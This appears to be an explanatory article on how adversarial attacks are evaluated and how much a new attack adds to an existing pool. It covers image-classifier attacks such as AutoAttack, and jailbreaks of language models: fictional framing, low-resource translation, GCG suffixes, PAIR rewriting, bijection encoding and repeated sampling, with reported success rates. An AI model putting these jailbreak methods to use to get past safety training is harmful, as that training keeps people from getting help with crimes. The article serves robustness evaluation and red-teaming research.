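# Attack Diversity in Adversarial Evaluation: Measuring Whether a New Attack Adds Information

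## How attacks are evaluated and what a new one could add

Adversarial evaluation means testing a machine learning model by trying to make it fail. The tester runs an attack, a procedure that changes or constructs inputs to make the model fail in a specified way, and records how often it succeeds. Researchers usually judge a new attack by this success rate and present it as an advance when it beats earlier attacks. But the rate doesn't show whether the new attack exposes anything the earlier ones missed. Research on attack diversity tries to measure what a new attack adds, mostly for image classifiers and large language models.

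An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters it until the label changes, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks that produce such examples against a deployed model as evasion attacks. Attackers can also alter physical objects. One team misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

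A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and its developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an attack that makes the model comply anyway. Some jailbreaks place the request in a fictional scene, while others translate it or add a string of characters found by a search program. In the formal account in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak typically transforms a plain harmful request into a new prompt, and a human or software judge decides whether the reply counts as a success. Testing an attack on a classifier requires no judge, because the classifier's label is either right or wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of such a clear criterion as one reason attacks on language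 models are harder to assess.

### Threat models and perturbation sizes

An attack's success means little until the tester has stated the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may know and change, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker sees the whole system including its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, claims about a defence are either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also ask testers to assume an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it.

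For images, the threat model normally limits the size of the perturbation, the difference between the altered picture and the original. Researchers measure that size with one of four norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three of them, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives formulas for all four:

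- ℓ0 is the number of values that change.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single value.

If an attack changes one pixel value by 3 and another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the size of the change is 2 under ℓ0, 7 under ℓ1, 5 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞. The largest size allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A common budget for images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they make the test precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

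Jailbreaks have no comparable measure. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues instead define a threat model for jailbreaks by a criterion for which replies count as failures, a population of harmful requests from which the tester draws, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

### Success rate, robust accuracy and the upper bound

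The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs or requests on which an attack succeeds. For images, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define it as the fraction of pictures for which the attack causes a wrong label while keeping the perturbation within ε. The rate therefore depends on the chosen budget ε, and an attack that does well at one value may do poorly at another. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If the model labels every unaltered picture correctly, the two figures add up to 100%.

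The tester wants to know a classifier's robust accuracy against the best possible attack, but real attacks give only an upper bound on it. For a given picture, let d be the size of the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier, and let D be the size of the one an attack finds, if it finds any. D can never be less than d. The picture is truly robust at budget ε if d is greater than ε, but the tester counts it as robust if D is greater than ε or the attack finds nothing. Every truly robust picture therefore passes the test, but so may some for which a better attack would have found a perturbation within the budget.

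A working adversarial example therefore proves that a weakness exists, while a failed search may reflect only the limits of the search. For this reason, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical work on attacks against text classifiers, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure. High robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that standard test suites cannot distinguish the two. An attack can also be weak because of its code. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of one well-known image attack from different software libraries. On a scale where 100% means matching the best result of all the attacks tested, one version reached 90.9% and another 26%.

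A mathematical verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes an input's label. It can fail to certify inputs that are robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, so the share it certifies tends to be lower than the true value. Verification is often computationally infeasible for large networks, so most testers rely on attacks. They run several because one attack may succeed where another fails. For images, they usually use AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Adding an attack to the set can lower the upper bound on the true value or leave it unchanged, and it improves the estimate only if it lowers the bound.

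The logic is less straightforward for jailbreaks because the judge can be wrong in both directions. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of the 50 replies from one model that the team reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. A lenient judge therefore counts some failed attacks as successes, which can make measured robustness lower than its true value.

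The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 90 attempts give a chance of about 60%, even though the attack is no better. Studies also count successes differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as broken if the judge rates any reply to it as a success, whereas the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts individual replies and compares the result with the rate of unsafe replies without any attack. Even without an attack, Vicuna, one of the three models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, complied with 24% of the requests in their original wording, according to the stricter judge.

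### The outcome table

Even a sound success rate is an average, so it doesn't show which inputs failed. An outcome table records which attack broke which input, with one row per input and one column per attack. The example below has ten inputs and three attacks, all under the same threat model.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | – |
| 2 | broken | broken | – |
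| 3 | broken | broken | – |
| 4 | broken | broken | – |
| 5 | broken | broken | – |
| 6 | broken | broken | – |
| 7 | – | broken | – |
| 8 | – | – | broken |
| 9 | – | – | broken |
| 10 | – | – | broken |
| Success rate | 60% | 70% | 30% |

B has the highest success rate and C has by far the lowest. Suppose that the tester already has A and can add only one more attack. B repeats the six failures that A found and adds input 7. C breaks none of the inputs that A breaks, but it adds inputs 8, 9 and 10, which is three times as many new failures as B adds.

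The attack pool is the set of existing attacks against which a tester compares a new one. An attack's marginal gain is how much a chosen score improves when that attack joins a given set. This gain depends on what is already in the set, a difficulty that Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, address by averaging the gain over the possible orders in which attacks could be added. Two attacks are largely redundant if they expose nearly the same failures, and complementary if together they expose more than either does alone.

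Carlini and colleagues already advised authors in 2019 to take the best attack on each input before averaging. They also warned against padding a test with near-copies, such as two standard image attacks that differ only in a random first step. They added that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. That holds when one attack dominates the pool, but it can be far from true for jailbreaks. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR with each of its three instruction templates. PAIR is a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 requests after three rounds, and at least one template succeeded on 88.

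All columns in such a table need the same inputs, model and judge, and for jailbreaks also a comparable number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests in their original wording to the model Llama 2. According to the stricter judge, none of the requests succeeded with one reply each, and half succeeded with 100 replies each, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A new attack that only makes more attempts could fill empty cells in the same way, and the table would make those extra attempts look like diversity.

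### What an attack can add

An attack can be informative without breaking any new inputs, though these are the easiest addition to count. If a new attack broke exactly the six inputs that A breaks, but with perturbations half the size, its column in the outcome table would be identical to A's, yet it would show that the model is more fragile than A had suggested. The difference would appear in the table at a smaller budget ε, where A would no longer break some of the six inputs and the new attack would still break them all. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats a failure at a smaller perturbation as more severe. It also observes that a robust accuracy of 90% at a fixed budget gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

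An attack may also reveal a new type of weakness. The attack type is the kind of change an attack makes or the kind of weakness it uses, while the optimisation method is the search procedure that finds the successful input. A faster search for the same kind of input can raise the success rate without showing where else the model is weak. A change of type can matter much more. Scionis and colleagues note that a model that resists small changes spread over the whole picture (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) may be considerably weaker against changes to a few pixels (ℓ0 and ℓ1). For language models, NIST distinguishes jailbreaks that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training from those that put a request into a form the safety training did not cover. An attack can also produce harmful output without revealing a meaningful new vulnerability. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to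 repeat harmful text that the attacker has supplied.

Two attacks can cause the same wrong output while changing the model's internal state in different ways. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the numbers each layer passes on make up its internal state. Two attacks may both make a model label a picture of a cat "dog", for example, by disturbing different parts of that computation. The term "failure pattern" covers both which inputs a model fails on and how it fails, in its output or in its internal state. Two attacks can match in one of these respects and differ in the other, so anyone who claims that an attack produces a new failure pattern needs to specify which is new.

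Finally, a new attack can give defenders better training examples. Developers often train a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples to make it resist them. According to Carlini and colleagues, a defence built this way can overfit to the attack used in training and then look stronger than it is when tested with the same attack. An attack's value to a defender therefore depends partly on how the model performs after training on it, which a table of test results cannot show. Some attacks are worth running mainly to diagnose a defence. Many image attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error, and attacks that don't use it should almost always do worse. If one of these succeeds on inputs where gradient-based attacks failed, the defence is probably hiding the gradient rather than removing the weakness. That finding holds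 even if the attack's overall success rate is low. Researchers' disagreements about which jailbreaks deserve a paper are partly about how much such contributions should count.

### Variety within one attack

In this literature, "diversity" can also mean variety among the outputs of a single attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies a language model that learns to write jailbreak prompts. The study converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, then takes the mean distance between all pairs of prompts written for the same harmful behaviour. In one training run, this distance fell to 64% of its starting value after 24 updates. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source testing framework, scores each of its jailbreaks on the diversity of the prompts it generates. One attack with a low score of 0.174 succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2,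 while another from the high-diversity group succeeded on 11.0%.

Such scores do not compare an attack with the rest of the pool. A jailbreak that puts every request into the same cipher produces similar prompts, but it may still break requests that no other attack can. Maple and colleagues found the opposite case. They also tested bijection learning, a jailbreak that teaches the model an encoding and then sends the request in it, on the same 100 requests to Mistral-7B. The best of its 36 settings broke 81 requests, and all the settings together broke all 100. PAIR had internal variety too, since its other templates broke 19 requests that its best one did not. Yet a tester who had already run all 36 settings of bijection learning would break no new requests on that model by adding PAIR.

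## Counting the inputs that only the new attack breaks

The most direct measure of what a new attack adds is the number of inputs it breaks that no attack in the pool breaks. To count them, the tester needs the per-input union, the set of inputs that at least one attack in the pool breaks. In the ten-input example, the best single attack is B, with a success rate of 70%, but the union of A, B and C contains all ten inputs. A tester who reports only B's rate puts the model's robust accuracy at 30%, when it is zero against the three attacks together.

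### Attack bundling

Papers on image classifiers often listed one error rate per attack and judged the defence by the highest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued that testers should take the worst result on each input, then average over the inputs. He called this attack bundling and built it into CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks.

The two procedures can give almost opposite results. Suppose we divide the inputs into n equal groups, and each of n attacks breaks all the inputs in a different group and no others. Each attack then has a success rate of 1/n, so the highest rate in the list is also 1/n. Together, however, the attacks break every input, so the union is 100% for any n. The highest rate is 50% with two attacks and 1% with a hundred.

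The union is at least as large as the highest single rate and at most as large as the sum of the rates, up to 100%. The rates alone narrow it no further. Given their separate rates, PAIR's three templates could together have broken anywhere from 69 to 100 of the 100 requests. The true figure of 88 is known only because Maple and colleagues recorded which requests each template broke. They point out that papers typically omit this overlap even when they report several settings of an attack, so readers cannot work out the union. The union can be much larger than the highest single rate for weak attacks too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting of bijection learning broke 17 requests and all 36 settings together broke 43.

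Bundling also assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on an input and keep whichever works. An attacker with a private copy of the model can do that. Goodfellow lists cases where this assumption may fail: a service may ban accounts that probe it, an attacker may see the input too late to try everything, and an input that fools a model with a random component may not fool it a moment later. In such cases the union can overstate the danger from a real attacker, though it still shows where the model is weak.

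### Marginal gain, leave-one-out loss and overlap

Let U(S) be the number of inputs that at least one attack in a set S breaks. An attack's marginal gain is U(S with the attack) − U(S). If a tester starts with A, the marginal gain is 1 for B and 3 for C.

An attack's leave-one-out loss is the number of inputs that drop out of the union of broken inputs when the tester removes that attack from the full set. It equals the attack's marginal gain when all the other attacks are already in the set.

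| Attack removed | Inputs it breaks | Union of the other two | Leave-one-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 3 |

A breaks six of the ten inputs, but its leave-one-out loss is zero because B breaks the same six. The zero means that A is replaceable while B is present, not that A is weak. It also doesn't justify removing several attacks at once. A and B have losses of 0 and 1, but a tester who dropped both would lose seven inputs.

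The Jaccard index measures how much two attacks overlap by dividing the number of inputs that both break by the number that at least one breaks. It is 6/7, or about 0.86, for A and B, and 0 for C paired with either of them. A high index indicates redundancy, but a low one can wrongly suggest variety when the attacks differ greatly in strength. If an attack D breaks only input 1, its index with B is 1/7, or about 0.14, even though D adds nothing to B.

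### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Bundling works with any list of attacks, and Goodfellow left the choice to the tester in his report. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a fixed list, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defence. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended image classifiers.

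Most papers at the time relied on projected gradient descent, or PGD, which moves a picture step by step along the gradient while keeping the change within the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to a fixed step size and to its usual loss, the score of the model's error that the attack tries to raise. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. They chose four attacks that fail for different reasons:

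- APGD-CE keeps the usual loss but adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T uses a loss that doesn't change when a defence scales the model's outputs up or down, and it aims at one wrong label after another.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and it still works on some models with unhelpful gradients.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and uses no gradient at all, so it can catch defences that hide the gradient.

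Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 classifiers without a random component, taken mostly from recent papers on defences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one classifier, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Most of that improvement did not require a variety of attacks, since APGD-T alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 45 of the 49 models.

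The results for individual attacks show where variety did matter. The table gives the robust accuracy of three of the models, labelled by their defences, under each attack at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with unlabelled data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
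| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the model trained with unlabelled data, the other three attacks together broke one picture in 10,000 that APGD-T had not. On the model with bilateral adversarial training, APGD-T and FAB-T had similar success rates but broke partly different pictures, so the union of the attacks broke 2.2 percentage points more pictures than the best single attack. That was the largest gap among the 49 models, and only five had a gap of more than one point.

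For the other 44, the main reason to run several attacks is that the tester doesn't know in advance which one will work, and a wrong choice can make a model look far more robust than it is. On one model, APGD-CE left a robust accuracy of 89.48% and APGD-T left zero. FAB-T broke nothing on k-winners-take-all, a defence whose output jumps abruptly as the picture changes, while Square Attack did best there. APGD-T was the safest single choice, less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model. A leave-one-out loss measured on one model doesn't capture the benefit of guarding against a wrong choice.

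### Removing attacks from AutoAttack

Running extra attacks as insurance takes more compute. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack in AutoAttack contributed in return. They used four models and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. Models M1 to M3 were trained on adversarial examples, and M4 used k-winners-take-all. The team ran APGD-CE alone, then added APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in AutoAttack's usual order, running each only on the images that earlier attacks had failed to break. They repeated this with and without random starting points, and with and without averaging the loss over random transformations of the image.

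The table shows the success rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with both options off. The last column gives the average number of forward and backward passes the attacks made through M1 per image.

| Attacks run | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Passes per picture (M1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
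| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On M1, FAB-T and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the compute and broke no additional images. On M3, FAB-T broke one more image in 1,000, about as much as the result changed when the team turned random starts on or off. On M4, Square Attack broke 109 more images.

Melis and colleagues recommend APGD-CE and APGD-T for ordinary robust models, and the full set where the tester suspects that the defence hides its gradient. They acknowledge that their evidence covers few models and one dataset. Following this advice also requires the tester to recognise when a gradient may be hidden, and one of the main warning signs comes from running Square Attack. Skipping Square Attack by default saves compute on most models but risks a serious error on a few.

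### Why the raw count flatters every new attack

Adding an attack never shrinks the union of broken inputs, even if the attack is weak. Goodfellow noted that n random restarts of one attack count as a bundle of n attacks, so a restart can break additional inputs just as a new method can. A positive count therefore shows that the extra attempts broke more inputs, but not that the new idea was responsible.

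The remedy is an equal-compute control. The tester uses the same amount of compute for more runs of the old attacks as for the new attack, then compares how many additional inputs each breaks. In a hypothetical example, the old attacks break 600 of 1,000 inputs.

| Attacks run | Inputs broken | Added to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pool | 600 | – |
| Pool and new attack | 608 | 8 |
| Pool and restarts of old attacks, same compute | 606 | 6 |

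A paper that reported only the gain of 8 would credit the new attack with 0.8 percentage points. Its advantage over more runs of the existing attacks is 2 inputs, or 0.2 points, and even that may be luck. If the 8 and the 6 have no inputs in common, a split at least this favorable to the new attack would occur by chance about 40% of the time, the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 14 tosses. The tester should repeat both arms with new random seeds before drawing conclusions from the difference.

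It matters which inputs each attack breaks, as well as how many. If the six inputs the restarts break are all among the new attack's eight, the new attack has mostly found what further restarts would have found anyway. If the two sets don't overlap and further restarts never break any of the new attack's eight, the new attack may have exposed a different weakness, even though the counts still differ by only 2.

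The control is fair only if the tester gives the extra compute to an old attack that benefits from it. Against k-winners-take-all, more runs of FAB-T, which had broken nothing, would have been an easy control to beat. Croce and Hein instead doubled the query limit of Square Attack and gave it ten restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, although they measured the second figure on only 500 images. By comparison, adding the other three attacks to the original Square Attack run had lowered robust accuracy by less than two percentage points.

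### When restarts lose to a new attack

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) includes a control of this kind. It compares MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that aims at each wrong label in turn, with ordinary PGD. Both attacks used the same number of gradient calculations, so ordinary PGD received nine times as many restarts.

PGD was stronger on a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it left a robust accuracy of 88.21% against MultiTargeted's 88.43%. MultiTargeted was stronger on two CIFAR-10 models, leaving 44.05% against PGD's 44.51% on one and 53.07% against 53.70% on the other. The union of PGD, MultiTargeted and a mixture of the two broke 3 more pictures per 10,000 than PGD alone on the MNIST model, and 48 and 65 more on the CIFAR-10 models.

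Restarts sometimes fall short because too few starting points lead to a wrong label that the attack can reach. Suppose that only one of two wrong labels is within reach of the budget and that half of PGD's random starting points lead away from it. Two restarts then succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%, while an attack that tries both wrong labels separately succeeds every time. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to the reachable label, PGD will need many restarts. Gowal and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where PGD stopped improving as they added restarts. The MNIST model's output varied less smoothly around each image, so starting from many places helped more than choosing the target label.

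### The same control for jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the simplest old method is to send the same request again. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much repeated sampling matters, using a published comparison on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation scored 89%, while GCG, which searches for a string of characters to attach to the request, scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies to each request and succeeded if the best one passed, whereas GCG drew only one. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

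Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the baseline. They sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful jailbreak. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably conclude that a new jailbreak scored on its best reply should have to beat repeated sampling of the unchanged request.

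Giving two attacks the same number of replies only roughly equalizes their compute. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Vicuna: DeepInception, which uses a fictional scene, and a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one reply, and the rewriting method succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When both had at most five replies, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The rewriting method also used more compute per reply, because it calls a model to revise each prompt and check each answer.

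Maple and colleagues' results with PAIR allow a similar comparison. On Mistral-7B, three rounds with the best template broke 69% of the requests, while one round with each of the three templates broke 48%. Both plans allow three replies, so repeating the best template worked better than using each template once. Three rounds with every template broke 88% in total, but that plan allows up to nine replies, and Maple and colleagues report no run in which the best template had nine. If every request had the same 69% chance of being broken and runs were independent, three full runs of the best template would break 97%. Requests differ in difficulty, which pulls the expected figure down towards 69%. The observed 88% lies between these limits, so it can't show that the other templates did more than reruns would have done.

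The judge's mistakes can also enlarge a union of jailbreaks, because the judge may wrongly mark any extra harmless reply as a success. Running the control with the same judge and the same number of replies removes much of this effect, unless the judge errs more often on one attack's replies.

### Order, models and the perturbation limit

Even with equal compute, an attack's marginal gain is specific to one test, and the order of the attacks can determine it almost entirely. On the model trained with unlabelled data, APGD-CE left a robust accuracy of 61.74% and FAB-T alone left 60.12%. If FAB-T ran straight after APGD-CE, it would break at least 162 more pictures per 10,000. If it ran after APGD-T, it would break at most one more. Melis and colleagues tested only the order in which APGD-T comes before FAB-T, so their result shows that FAB-T is redundant beside APGD-T, not that it is a poor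 attack. Shapley values are one way to address this dependence on order.

The choice of models matters just as much. Square Attack's average gain over M1 to M4 is about 2.7 points, but that average doesn't represent its gain on any one of them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps Square Attack but leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models tested. That may be sound for those models, but FAB-T was the strongest single attack on the model with bilateral adversarial training. Testing a new attack only on similar models can make it look redundant or indispensable, depending on which kind is chosen.

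The perturbation limit has a similar effect. At a limit of zero no attack breaks anything, and at a large enough limit every competent attack breaks everything, so marginal gains can appear only in between. Croce and Hein tested one classifier with a random component at two limits. The other attacks broke about 2% of the images that had survived APGD-CE at 4/255 and about 15% at 8/255.

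## Distance from the best result of all known attacks

The number of inputs an attack breaks depends on the perturbation limit, because an input counts as broken only if the attack succeeds within that limit. Some researchers instead record how large a perturbation the attack needed on each input. They can then compare it with the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found, which covers all limits at once.

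### Minimum-norm attacks and the robustness curve

APGD and Square Attack search within a limit ε that the tester sets in advance. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB-T, instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without a set limit. The tester records the size of that perturbation for each picture. After one run, the tester can calculate robust accuracy at any ε by counting the pictures that needed a perturbation larger than ε.

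The robustness curve plots these values against ε. It starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack produces a lower curve. Since any attack may miss the smallest perturbation, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

Testing defences at a single perturbation size ε can be misleading, because the more robust of two models at one ε may be the less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as ε changed. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten defences moved at least two places.

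### How AttackBench scores an attack

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) turned these curves into a score for attacks. They had noticed that papers on new attacks compared them with older ones using different models, code and amounts of compute.

The procedure starts with a set of defended and undefended models. Every attack runs on the same images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Many attacks make one pass of each kind per step, so the cap allows them 1,000 steps. Capping steps instead of queries would favour attacks that make several passes per step.

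The software wraps the model and counts the passes, so nobody has to change the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero so that the attack can't make further progress. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better. For attacks with a fixed limit ε, the software doubles or halves ε until it has bracketed the smallest value at which the attack succeeds, then narrows the range, all within the same 2,000 queries.

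The next step takes, for each picture, the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These minima form the attack frontier. The frontier has its own robustness curve, which never lies above the curve of a single attack. Let ρ₀ be the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures and ε₀ the smallest ε at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. An attack's optimality on that model is

optimality = (ρ₀ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ × ε₀ − area under the frontier's curve),

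with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ₀ × ε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded below ε₀, so such an attack scores 0%. An attack that matches the frontier on every picture scores 100%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over the models and rank the attacks by the result. Scionis and colleagues call the same measure the Attack Optimality Index.

### Three attacks on four pictures

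The table gives the smallest perturbation that each of three hypothetical attacks found for each of four pictures, measured in brightness steps under ℓ∞. The model labels all four unaltered pictures correctly, so ρ₀ is 1.

| Picture | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 10 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 8.75 | 5 |
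| Optimality | 75% | 70% | 25% | 100% |

The frontier's curve reaches zero at 10, the largest of the four minima. The area under an attack's curve is the average of its perturbation sizes, with anything above 10 counted as 10. For X, this area is (2 + 3 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 6.25, so its optimality is (10 − 6.25) / (10 − 5) = 75%.

A quicker way to get the same score is to add up how far each perturbation falls below ε₀ and divide by the frontier's total. With ε₀ = 10, X's perturbations fall short by 8, 7, 0 and 0, a total of 15. The frontier's fall short by 8, 8, 4 and 0, a total of 20, so the score is again 15/20 = 75%.

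A tester can score a set of attacks the same way, using the set's best result on each picture. X and Y together reach 80%, Y and Z reach 90%, and X and Z reach 95%. X and Y rank highest individually but form the worst pair, because both do well on pictures 1 and 2 and neither does well on picture 3. Z ranks last, yet it adds 20 points to X's score, while Y adds only 5.

The index also reflects differences that don't appear in an outcome table. At a limit of 8, X and Y break the same pictures, so Y's marginal gain in the table would be zero. On the index, Y's marginal gain is 5 points because it needs one brightness step less than X on picture 2.

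### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues gathered 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the original implementations, for a total of 102 versions, counting each norm separately. They tested every version on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection on four ImageNet models. The table shows the attack that ranked first in each norm.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | Optimality | ImageNet | Optimality |
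|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-T | 97.6% | APGD-T | 99.2% |

σ-zero, PDPGD (Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent) and DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) are minimum-norm attacks. The APGD attacks did well even though their inventors designed them for a fixed limit. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so other attacks found smaller perturbations than the winner on at least some pictures.

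A high success rate did not guarantee a high optimality score. With no limit on the perturbation, PDPGD fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 99.5% of images under ℓ0, but its optimality was 39.3% because it changed many more values than necessary.

Under ℓ1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version from a library called ART scored 26% because it made five random starts by default instead of one. The extra starts used up the queries before the search could reach smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, the original scored only 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while a version from another library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that these two versions used different losses by default.

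These gaps are much larger than most differences between rival attacks near the top of the ranking. A new attack can therefore look like a great advance simply because the comparison used a poor version of an old one. A shared query cap doesn't solve this problem, and for ART it made the difference between versions matter more. Testers also need to run several versions of each old attack, or at least the best one known.

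### Why separate rankings miss complementary attacks

AttackBench measures the distance between each attack and the frontier, but it gives no method for choosing a set of attacks. Choosing the top-ranked attacks can produce a redundant set, as X, Y and Z show. Scionis and colleagues make this objection to the ranking. They also object that if every attack gets the same number of queries, a tester uses as many on an attack that has stopped improving after 100 as on one that is still improving after 900.

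An attack that ranks first can still be left out of a set. DDN ranked first under ℓ2 in AttackBench on both datasets, but it received no queries when Scionis and colleagues assembled their ℓ2 sets from a pool that included it. The two projects used different models and partly different attacks, so DDN may also have been weaker in the second setting.

### Dividing a query budget among attacks

Scionis and colleagues treat choosing a set of attacks as an allocation problem. A tester has Q queries per picture and decides how many each attack gets, excluding an attack by giving it zero. The aim is to maximize average optimality across a group of training models. In their experiments, Q was 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000, and no single run could have more than 1,000 queries.

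Seven minimum-norm attacks were available, though not all of them work in every norm. One was a new version of APGD that adjusts its limit on perturbation size during the run to find the smallest perturbation. Most of the attacks could restart from up to five random points, and all could aim at any of the nine most likely wrong labels. A restart could receive queries only if the attack's ordinary run also received some, and a run aimed at one wrong label could not receive more queries than the run aimed at the next more likely one.

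There are far too many possible allocations to try them all, so they used a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step and never takes it back. Starting from nothing, the method considers every permitted increase in the queries of a single run, in multiples of 100. It scores each increase by

(optimality after the increase − optimality before it) / queries added,

makes the increase with the highest value, and repeats. It stops when the budget has no room for another increase or when no increase helps.

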